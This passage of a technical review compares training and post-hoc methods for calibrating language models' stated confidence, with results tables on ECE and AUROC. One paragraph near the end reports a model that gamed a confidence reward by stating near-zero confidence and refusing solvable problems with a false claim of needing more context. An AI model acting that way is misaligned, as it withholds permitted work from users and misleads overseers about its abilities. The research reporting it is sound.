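| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
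| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

RLCR's lead in average ECE depends on SimpleQA. Without that dataset, the log-loss classifier averages 0.16 and RLCR 0.18. The squared-error classifier does very well on SimpleQA and very badly on GSM8K, probably because it gives low confidence to most unfamiliar answers, which works only when most of the answers are wrong.

The AUROC results are much more consistent, with RLCR matching or beating both classifiers on all six datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore seems to transfer better than the right level of confidence does. RLCR also remains somewhat incoherent on new subjects, where its confidences in contradictory answers often add up to more than 1.

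Damani and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from the reward or the written analysis. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 to 113 tokens. Most of the gain therefore comes from the reward. On unfamiliar questions, skipping the analysis raised ECE from 0.21 to 0.26.

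### Two classifiers with very different results

The classifiers did better in mathematics. When Damani and colleagues trained on a large set of math problems, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched the classifiers' AUROC only after a warm-up in which the model learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1.

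As a side effect, the warm-up lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding a classifier to a GRPO-trained model barely improved its calibration. On AIME 2024, expected calibration error fell only from 0.370 to 0.363. They conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards distorts the model's internal representations too badly for post-hoc methods to improve calibration much.

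The difference between the two classifiers is a simpler explanation:

| | Damani and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A full language model with 7 billion parameters | A network with three layers |
| Input | The question and the whole response | The 20 highest log-probabilities at each token |
| Training target | Whether this response is right | The share of right responses to the question |

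Ma's classifier isn't given the question, the reasoning or the hidden states, so its failure can't show that the hidden states have lost their information. Its training target is also the same for every response to a question, so training doesn't teach it to tell which responses are right.

The starting ECE of 0.370 is for a score based on token probabilities, while the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.515. Averaged over five sets of math problems, the token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.749, but the classifier built from token probabilities had only 0.575, so it lost much of the information in its input. RLCR's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.753, about the same as the raw token score. As on HotpotQA, the paper's baselines don't include the obvious comparison, which is token probabilities after Platt scaling.

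### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), is a response to a drop in accuracy that they observed with RLCR. On the five sets of math problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.4% after GRPO and 56.5% after RLCR. DCPO gives each part of the response its own reward:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
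2. The reasoning and answer earn the usual 1 or 0, and this reward changes only the probabilities of those tokens.
3. The confidence earns −|q − target|, and this reward changes only the probabilities of the confidence tokens.
4. The target is halfway between the correctness of this response (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question.

If two of the eight responses are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six. The group's success rate makes the signal less noisy, and the model still learns from the individual result to tell right responses from wrong ones.

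DCPO avoided the loss of accuracy, averaging 60.8%. Its calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, with an average ECE of 0.128 against 0.139. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the two methods' ECEs differed by at most 0.014 on each of the five sets, while DCPO's accuracy was 1.6 to 5.9 points higher. DCPO's AUROC for Qwen3-8B was also higher on the three sets with published figures, for example 0.914 against 0.823 on AIME 2024.

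The theory behind DCPO is weaker than the results. Ma and colleagues prove that in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy conflict with changes that improve calibration. But their proof compares the model's average confidence with its accuracy and ignores how higher accuracy itself improves calibration. RLCR instead scores each answer separately. If a model states 0.95 confidence in every answer, its calibration penalty is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one, so both parts of RLCR's reward favor right answers.

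RLCR's reward formula may also explain the lost accuracy. At a given confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. On a hard question where the model states a calibrated confidence of 0.05, the difference is only 0.1, so getting the question right hardly affects the reward. This would fit Ma's data, where RLCR lost almost nothing on MATH-500 but about 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

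DCPO's confidence reward also has a flaw. As Tan and colleagues point out, it isn't a proper scoring rule. It uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, so a model gets the highest expected reward by stating the median target instead of the average. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of being right and can't tell which of its responses are right. The target is 0.875 three times out of four and 0.375 otherwise, so the best number to state is 0.875, not 0.75. Squaring the difference would make 0.75 the best choice.

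Training the confidence separately is not enough. Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and applied only the Brier reward to its analysis and confidence. ECE fell to 0.08 on HotpotQA, but AUROC was only 0.53. DCPO trains the answers and the confidence at the same time, which might be why it does better, though the models and tasks also differ.

### Training the ranking directly

Some training methods improve token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) begin *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* by explaining why GRPO can damage the ranking of a model's answers. The ranking uses the average log-probability of each response's tokens. For each pair of one right and one wrong response to the same question, t is the right response's average minus the wrong one's, and the pair is in the correct order if t is positive.

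They show that, to a first approximation, GRPO raises the sum of the t values. But a higher sum doesn't mean more pairs are in the correct order. If two pairs go from 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5 and −0.1, the sum doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but only one pair is still in the correct order. GRPO gives every pair the same weight, even those with a large positive t.

Their method, CAPO (calibration-aware policy optimization), instead minimizes

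log(1 + exp(−t / τ))

for each pair, where τ sets how sharply the method distinguishes between pairs. The weight of a pair in training is then proportional to σ(−t / τ). With τ = 0.5, a pair with t = −0.3 has a weight of 0.65, and one with t = 0.3 has a weight of 0.35. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. CAPO also ignores right answers that the original model finds very improbable, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers that it finds very probable, since their reasoning may be nearly right.

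On AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model had 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. Accuracy with CAPO was about the same or better. These AUROCs compare only responses to the same question, so a model can't score well just by recognizing hard questions.

Better ranking also helps when choosing among several answers. With confidence-based selection, training with CAPO rather than GRPO yielded three more correct answers on the 60 AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, a gain of 5 percentage points. Damani and colleagues found that weighting votes by RLCR's stated confidence beat ordinary majority voting.

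The theory shows only that GRPO doesn't have to improve the ranking. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that it must make the ranking worse rests on their experiments. CAPO's score isn't a probability, so a user who needs one still has to rescale the score after training. Rescaling can't improve the ranking, so the relevant post-hoc method to compare with CAPO is a classifier that reads the response, which the study doesn't include.

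### The model's habitual numbers

Reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model already produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled the confidence levels that three open models stated before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and confidence was high even when the answer was wrong.

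This slows down learning. If the model states the value qᵢ with probability πᵢ, the training signal for that value is

πᵢ × (reward for qᵢ − average reward)

Suppose the right confidence is 0.3, but the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under the Brier reward, 0.3 scores much better than 0.95, but the training signal favoring 0.3 is only 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

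When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Its stated confidence mostly shifted between a few high values. From MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Damani and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the same model on HotpotQA, where RLCR reduced its ECE only from 0.34 to 0.23 and its AUROC was 0.58.

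The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and mark them.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with the average of its own correctness and the question's success rate, much like DCPO's target.
3. Draw equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
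4. Train the model to write the confidence in all of these responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only in the right ones.

If a model solves a question in 15 of 50 attempts, its correct responses get a confidence of 0.65 and its wrong ones get 0.15. The model learns to state low confidence without learning from bad solutions. Wang and colleagues report that starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR and DCPO, while accuracy stayed similar. CalibSFT requires another 50 responses per training question and an extra stage of training.

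### Teaching the model to state a probe's estimate

Developers could use a probe's estimates as training targets instead of using a reward. They would train the probe on answers marked correct or incorrect, run it on many more answers, and fine-tune the model to state the probe's estimate as its confidence. Users could then see the estimate without access to the hidden states.

When a model is trained to repeat a probe's confidence estimates, the first post-hoc baseline is the probe itself, since a model that imitates it perfectly gets the same scores. Damani's linear probe ranked HotpotQA answers little better than guessing, so a model trained on its estimates would learn little about which answers are wrong.

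The second baseline is Platt scaling of the model's original stated confidence. In the forecasting study described earlier, the probe ranked forecasts about as well as the stated confidence did, but was better calibrated. Rescaling the stated confidence might achieve the same improvement without fine-tuning. Training the model to state the probe's estimate is most promising where the probe ranks answers clearly better than the stated confidence does, as it did for the small instruction-tuned models that almost always stated a number near the maximum.

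### Rescaling a trained model

A model trained for calibration can still need rescaling. RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA is 0.03, which leaves little to correct, but it averages 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets. Damani and colleagues don't report RLCR's scores after rescaling.

A single map from stated to corrected confidence wouldn't work well for all subjects, because RLCR's confidence tends to be too low on some datasets and too high on others. On CommonsenseQA, 91% of its answers were right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30 must come mostly from confidence that is too low. On SimpleQA, 12% were right, so most of the ECE of 0.34 must come from confidence that is too high. A map fitted to one of these datasets would make calibration worse on the other.

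Rescaling RLCR's stated confidence with marked answers from the new subject could improve it a lot. RLCR's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.24, while stating 12% every time would score a better 0.11. Platt scaling could get at least close to that while keeping RLCR's ranking of the answers. It can't make the ordinary RLVR model's stated confidence useful, because an AUROC of 0.50 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Training and rescaling are therefore better seen as complements, since training teaches the model to separate right answers from wrong ones and rescaling adjusts its overall level of confidence for each subject.

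### Where each approach is ahead

| Criterion | Which approach is ahead | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on familiar questions | RLCR on HotpotQA; level with classifiers on mathematics | Neither comparison included rescaled token probabilities |
| Calibration on a new subject, without marked answers | No clear winner | RLCR's lead in average ECE comes from one dataset |
| Calibration on a new subject, with marked answers | Probably rescaling, applied to whichever score ranks best | Untested for RLCR |
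| Discrimination on familiar questions | Depends on the task: token probabilities or RLCR on HotpotQA, classifiers on mathematics | A warm-up lets RLCR catch up on mathematics |
| Discrimination on a new subject | RLCR | Token probabilities were better on the two math datasets |
| Cost of setting up | Rescaling | It needs marked answers from the right subject |
| Cost per answer | Rescaled token probabilities, then RLCR without the analysis | Dropping the analysis worsens calibration |

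Someone who can't retrain the model can use only the post-hoc methods. If the provider makes token probabilities available, rescaling them is the natural first thing to try. When RLVR is already planned, adding a calibration reward takes little compute beyond that needed for the extra tokens, while a classifier like Damani's requires training a second large model and running it on every answer. For hard mathematics, DCPO looks safer than RLCR because it kept accuracy higher at about the same ECE.

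## Where in the response a trained confidence is stated

RLCR and DCPO both train a model to state its confidence after the answer. A developer could also train it to state its confidence before reasoning, or to flag doubts partway through. The position determines how much text the model can base its confidence on, which affects which target the confidence should be trained toward.

### Two targets for the same eight rollouts

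Suppose a model attempts a training question eight times and gets six answers right. If it states its confidence before reasoning, the question-level target is 0.75 in all eight rollouts. If it states its confidence after answering, it can instead have an answer-level target, which is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

Using the answer-level target for the early confidence does little harm on average. If the model states q in every rollout, the mean squared error is

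(6(1 − q)² + 2q²) / 8 = (q − 0.75)² + 0.1875

This is still lowest at q = 0.75, though the individual results make the training signal noisier. Using the question-level target for the later confidence is a more serious mismatch, because the model then gets the highest reward for stating 0.75 even when its reasoning has clearly gone wrong.

### Training both estimates

CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues developed at Cohere Labs, trains a model to state both numbers. Each response contains a confidence, the reasoning, the answer and a second confidence, in that order. Its reward is the sum of four equally weighted terms:

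reward = c + f + [1 − (q₁ − s)²] + [1 − (q₂ − c)²]

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the share of rollouts that are right. The format term f is 1 if the response follows the format, and a badly formatted response gets no reward. The early confidence q₁ has the question-level target s, and the later confidence q₂ has the answer-level target c.

When Finlay and colleagues used all four terms from the start, the early confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. This happened because GRPO compares the total rewards of responses to the same question. With s = 0.75, lowering the early confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the reward by only 0.02. With a later confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1.8 more than a wrong one, which swamps the signal for the early confidence. If every rollout has the same early confidence, that signal disappears.

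Their remedy is a warm-up stage that rewards only the format and the early confidence. It takes 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 for a 30-billion-parameter one. CalibSFT, the fine-tuning method from Wang and colleagues, also widens the model's range of confidence values before the main training.

### The controlled comparison

Finlay and colleagues trained several other methods on the same 30,000 math problems. The "lite" versions keep each original method's confidence position and target but leave out other features, such as separate rewards for different parts of the response. COREA puts the confidence after the answer but uses the question-level target, while CoCA puts it only before the reasoning. The table shows results on new problems of the same kind. CALIBER's scores are for its later confidence.

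| Method | Position | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After | Answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After | Question | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | After | Average of both | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | Before | Question | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | Both | Matched to position | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

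At 7B, CALIBER's ECE is less than half that of the next-best method. At 30B, its ECE is almost the same as that of several other methods, and RLCR has a better AUROC and a better Brier score (0.110 against 0.115). CALIBER's accuracy is 0.9 points below ordinary RLVR's at 7B and 1.6 points below at 30B.

CoCA-lite's ECE of 0.023 at 30B is of little use, because its confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score of 0.143 is about what it would get with the same accuracy if it stated 83% confidence every time.

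The researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and chose the best one for each method using the same problems they report scores on, so all the scores in the table may be a little too good. This probably doesn't explain CALIBER's lead at 7B, where only the last checkpoint came after the warm-up. The tests on unfamiliar tasks don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't use them to choose checkpoints.

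### Whether the early confidence worked

The next table compares accuracy with CALIBER's mean confidence before reasoning and after answering. The means are calculated from the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Accuracy, 7B | Before, 7B | After, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | Before, 30B | After, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 93% | 83% |
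| GPQA | 38% | 52% | 43% | 58% | 89% | 59% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 71% | 57% | 89% | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 35% | 5% | 88% | 45% |

The 30B model's early confidence is close to 90% on every benchmark, even SimpleQA, where it gets 5% of the questions right. It is also nearly the same for questions the model goes on to answer correctly as for those it gets wrong (89.0% and 88.8% on GPQA). The warm-up therefore did not produce a useful early estimate in this model. The later confidence is much better, though still far too high on SimpleQA.

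At 7B, the average change between the two estimates is small. Across the three unfamiliar tasks, confidence rose by an average of 4.97 points when the answer was right and fell by an average of 3.61 points when it was wrong. But on GPQA, confidence fell even for right answers, and on TriviaQA it rose even for wrong ones.

Individual changes can be much larger. One problem says that 196 people have a flu after two rounds of infection and asks how many people each person infected per round. The 7B model started with a confidence of 0.80, set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the answer had to be a whole number. It guessed 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30. The right answer is 13. In this case, the reasoning contained evidence of an error that wasn't in the question.

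### Swapping the targets

To test whether matching each target to its position matters, Finlay and colleagues trained a version with the targets swapped. The table gives the ECE of the later confidence and, for comparison, that of the best method that states only one confidence.

| Questions | CALIBER, 7B | Swapped, 7B | Best single, 7B | CALIBER, 30B | Swapped, 30B | Best single, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
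| Mathematics, as in training | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.090 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.111 | 0.256 | 0.119 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.374 |

On familiar mathematics at 7B, the swapped version has a slightly better ECE and Brier score, while CALIBER has a better AUROC. On the unfamiliar tasks, CALIBER has a clearly lower ECE in all six comparisons.

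On every set of questions except SimpleQA, CALIBER's advantage over the swapped version is larger at 30B than at 7B. But the two versions may also have had different training schedules at 30B. The paper describes the swapped version as training for 400 steps in its first stage and 100 in its second. That matches CALIBER at 7B, but at 30B CALIBER trained for 100 steps in its first stage and 400 in its second. The first stage of the swapped version also rewarded right answers, which CALIBER's warm-up didn't.

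Results for the other methods give less support to the idea that the later confidence needs an answer-level target. RLCR and COREA-lite differ mainly in their target, which is answer-level for RLCR and question-level for COREA-lite. Across four question sets and two model sizes, each has the lower ECE in four of the eight cases, but COREA-lite has the higher AUROC in seven. This can happen because AUROC over many questions mostly rewards recognizing which questions are hard, and a question-level target gives a less noisy signal for that. A question-level target can't teach a model to tell apart two answers to the same question, but these scores barely measure that ability.

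Finlay and colleagues suggest that an early estimate of the question's difficulty lets the model use its later confidence to assess the particular answer. The 30B results fit this explanation poorly, because CALIBER's best result on unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA, came from a model whose early confidence was almost constant.

### Stating confidence only before the answer

CoCA-lite's failure doesn't show that early confidence is useless, because CoCA-lite lacks the feature that makes the original CoCA work. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the confidence tokens and the answer tokens separate rewards, as DCPO does. It also rescales each reward by its spread within the group, so the large differences in accuracy no longer hide the small differences in confidence.

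Applying both rewards to the whole response instead lowered AUROC on code questions from 0.74 to 0.52, close to CoCA-lite's result at 30B. Average AUROC on mathematics and factual questions hardly changed.

The main experiments trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics only. On code and factual questions, CoCA's stated confidence had a higher AUROC than a question-only probe in all six comparisons. A model can therefore learn to state a pre-reasoning confidence that transfers to new subjects better than a probe does, at least for ranking questions.

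The next table compares the 7B version with two methods that need an answer first. "Tokens" means the average number generated before the confidence is available.

| Questions | AUROC, CoCA | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, voting | Tokens, CoCA | Tokens, RLCR | Tokens, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 10 | 840 | 9,549 |
| Code | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 10 | 209 | 1,996 |
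| Factual | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 10 | 122 | 1,685 |

Much of CoCA's deficit in mathematics comes from two AIME tests with 30 questions each. On GSM8K, CoCA and RLCR both have an AUROC of 0.66, and on MATH-500, CoCA has 0.86 and RLCR has 0.91. The token savings matter only if the system can use the early confidence estimate, for instance to send the question to another model, because a user who wants the answer anyway still has to wait for it.

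### Marking doubt during reasoning

A third option is to train the model to flag doubtful steps as it writes them. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer scored −2 without a marker and 0 with one.

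With these numbers, an answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 3.5p with a marker and 7p − 2 without one, assuming the marker itself doesn't change the answer. Adding the marker therefore gives a higher average reward when p is below 2/3.5, or about 0.57. This makes the marker closer to a yes-or-no judgment than to a confidence estimate, and anyone who wants a threshold other than 0.57 has to train the model again.

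A probe determined whether to act on the marker. Together they caught 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 15% for the untrained model.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version that states its confidence at the end, and used each signal to decide when to look up documents. Over 2,500 questions, using the end confidence, 41.6% of answers exactly matched the reference and the model looked up documents for 48% of questions. Using the marker, 40.9% matched and the model looked up documents for 61%. But the model always finished an answer before the lookup and then answered again, so this test didn't use the marker's main potential advantage, which is that it can interrupt the reasoning.

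### Confidence in the reasoning itself

A model can also state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model write both numbers after the answer, so the position stays the same as in RLCR. With answer confidence q and reasoning confidence r, the reward is

c − (q − c)² − 0.4(q − r)² for a right answer

c − (q − c)² − 0.15r² for a wrong answer

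The extra term for right answers brings the two confidences closer together, and the one for wrong answers penalizes confidence in the reasoning behind them.

This reward slightly favors understatement. If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximizes its reward by stating about 0.47 for the answer and 0.35 for the reasoning. r is trained only on whether the final answer is right, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning still raises it.

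Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both. On mathematics, it had an ECE of 0.18 and an accuracy of 56.5% with RL-ARC, compared with 0.22 and 54.8% with RLCR. Qwen3-8B benefited more, as its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.76 with RLCR to 0.83 with RL-ARC.

Lee and Lee also randomly reassigned RL-ARC's confidences among the 7B model's answers, keeping the same set of numbers but breaking their connection to individual answers. ECE rose only from 0.18 to 0.19 on mathematics and from 0.16 to 0.19 on the unfamiliar tasks. On mathematics, the shuffled confidences still had a lower ECE than RLCR's real ones, so most of the gain there could come from a better overall distribution of confidence rather than better recognition of errors. An ablation on the unfamiliar tasks also supports this explanation, since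 the penalty on wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15 and the term for right answers alone gave 0.21.

### Whether confidence training changes the reasoning

Training a model to state its confidence could also change how it reasons, because the same parameters produce both. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, tested this by fine-tuning two small models on nothing but confidence labels:

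1. Sample ten responses to each of about 750 GSM8K problems.
2. Label each problem with the percentage of answers that are right.
3. Let the model write its reasoning and answer, then ask for its confidence.
4. Train the model only on the tokens of the confidence statement, with the label as the target.

GPT-4.1 found self-checking in 20% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses after training, compared with under 1.5% before. The checks included phrases such as "let me double-check" and were most common when the stated confidence was low. The average response grew from 227 to 289 tokens, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06. No training target contained an example of checking.

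As a control, Jang and colleagues trained the model on random confidence labels. Its accuracy was 2.1 points lower and its responses were 49 tokens shorter than those of the correctly trained version, so about four-fifths of the increases in accuracy and length disappeared. This is good evidence that the content of the labels matters. But the published results for this control don't include its rate of self-checking. The self-checking measure also includes checks that fix nothing, and most rechecks in larger reasoning models only confirm the existing answer.

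When the prompt asked for confidence before the reasoning began, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, and it fell further without a penalty for departing from the original model's reasoning. When the prompt asked for confidence after the answer, the model did better without this penalty.

Confidence training can damage the answers even more. Li, Wu and colleagues first trained a model for accuracy and then rewarded only its early confidence. The model learned to state a confidence near 0 and refuse solvable problems, for example by claiming it needed more context. This is confidence reward hacking, because a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated when every rollout fails. Training for accuracy and confidence together avoided this.

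Guo and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model to state its confidence at the end and found almost no effect on its reasoning. They compared the probability of each token before and after training, and the change was concentrated in the confidence digit. They used reinforcement learning on factual questions, while Jang and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on arithmetic, so the difference in results could come from the method, the task or the model.
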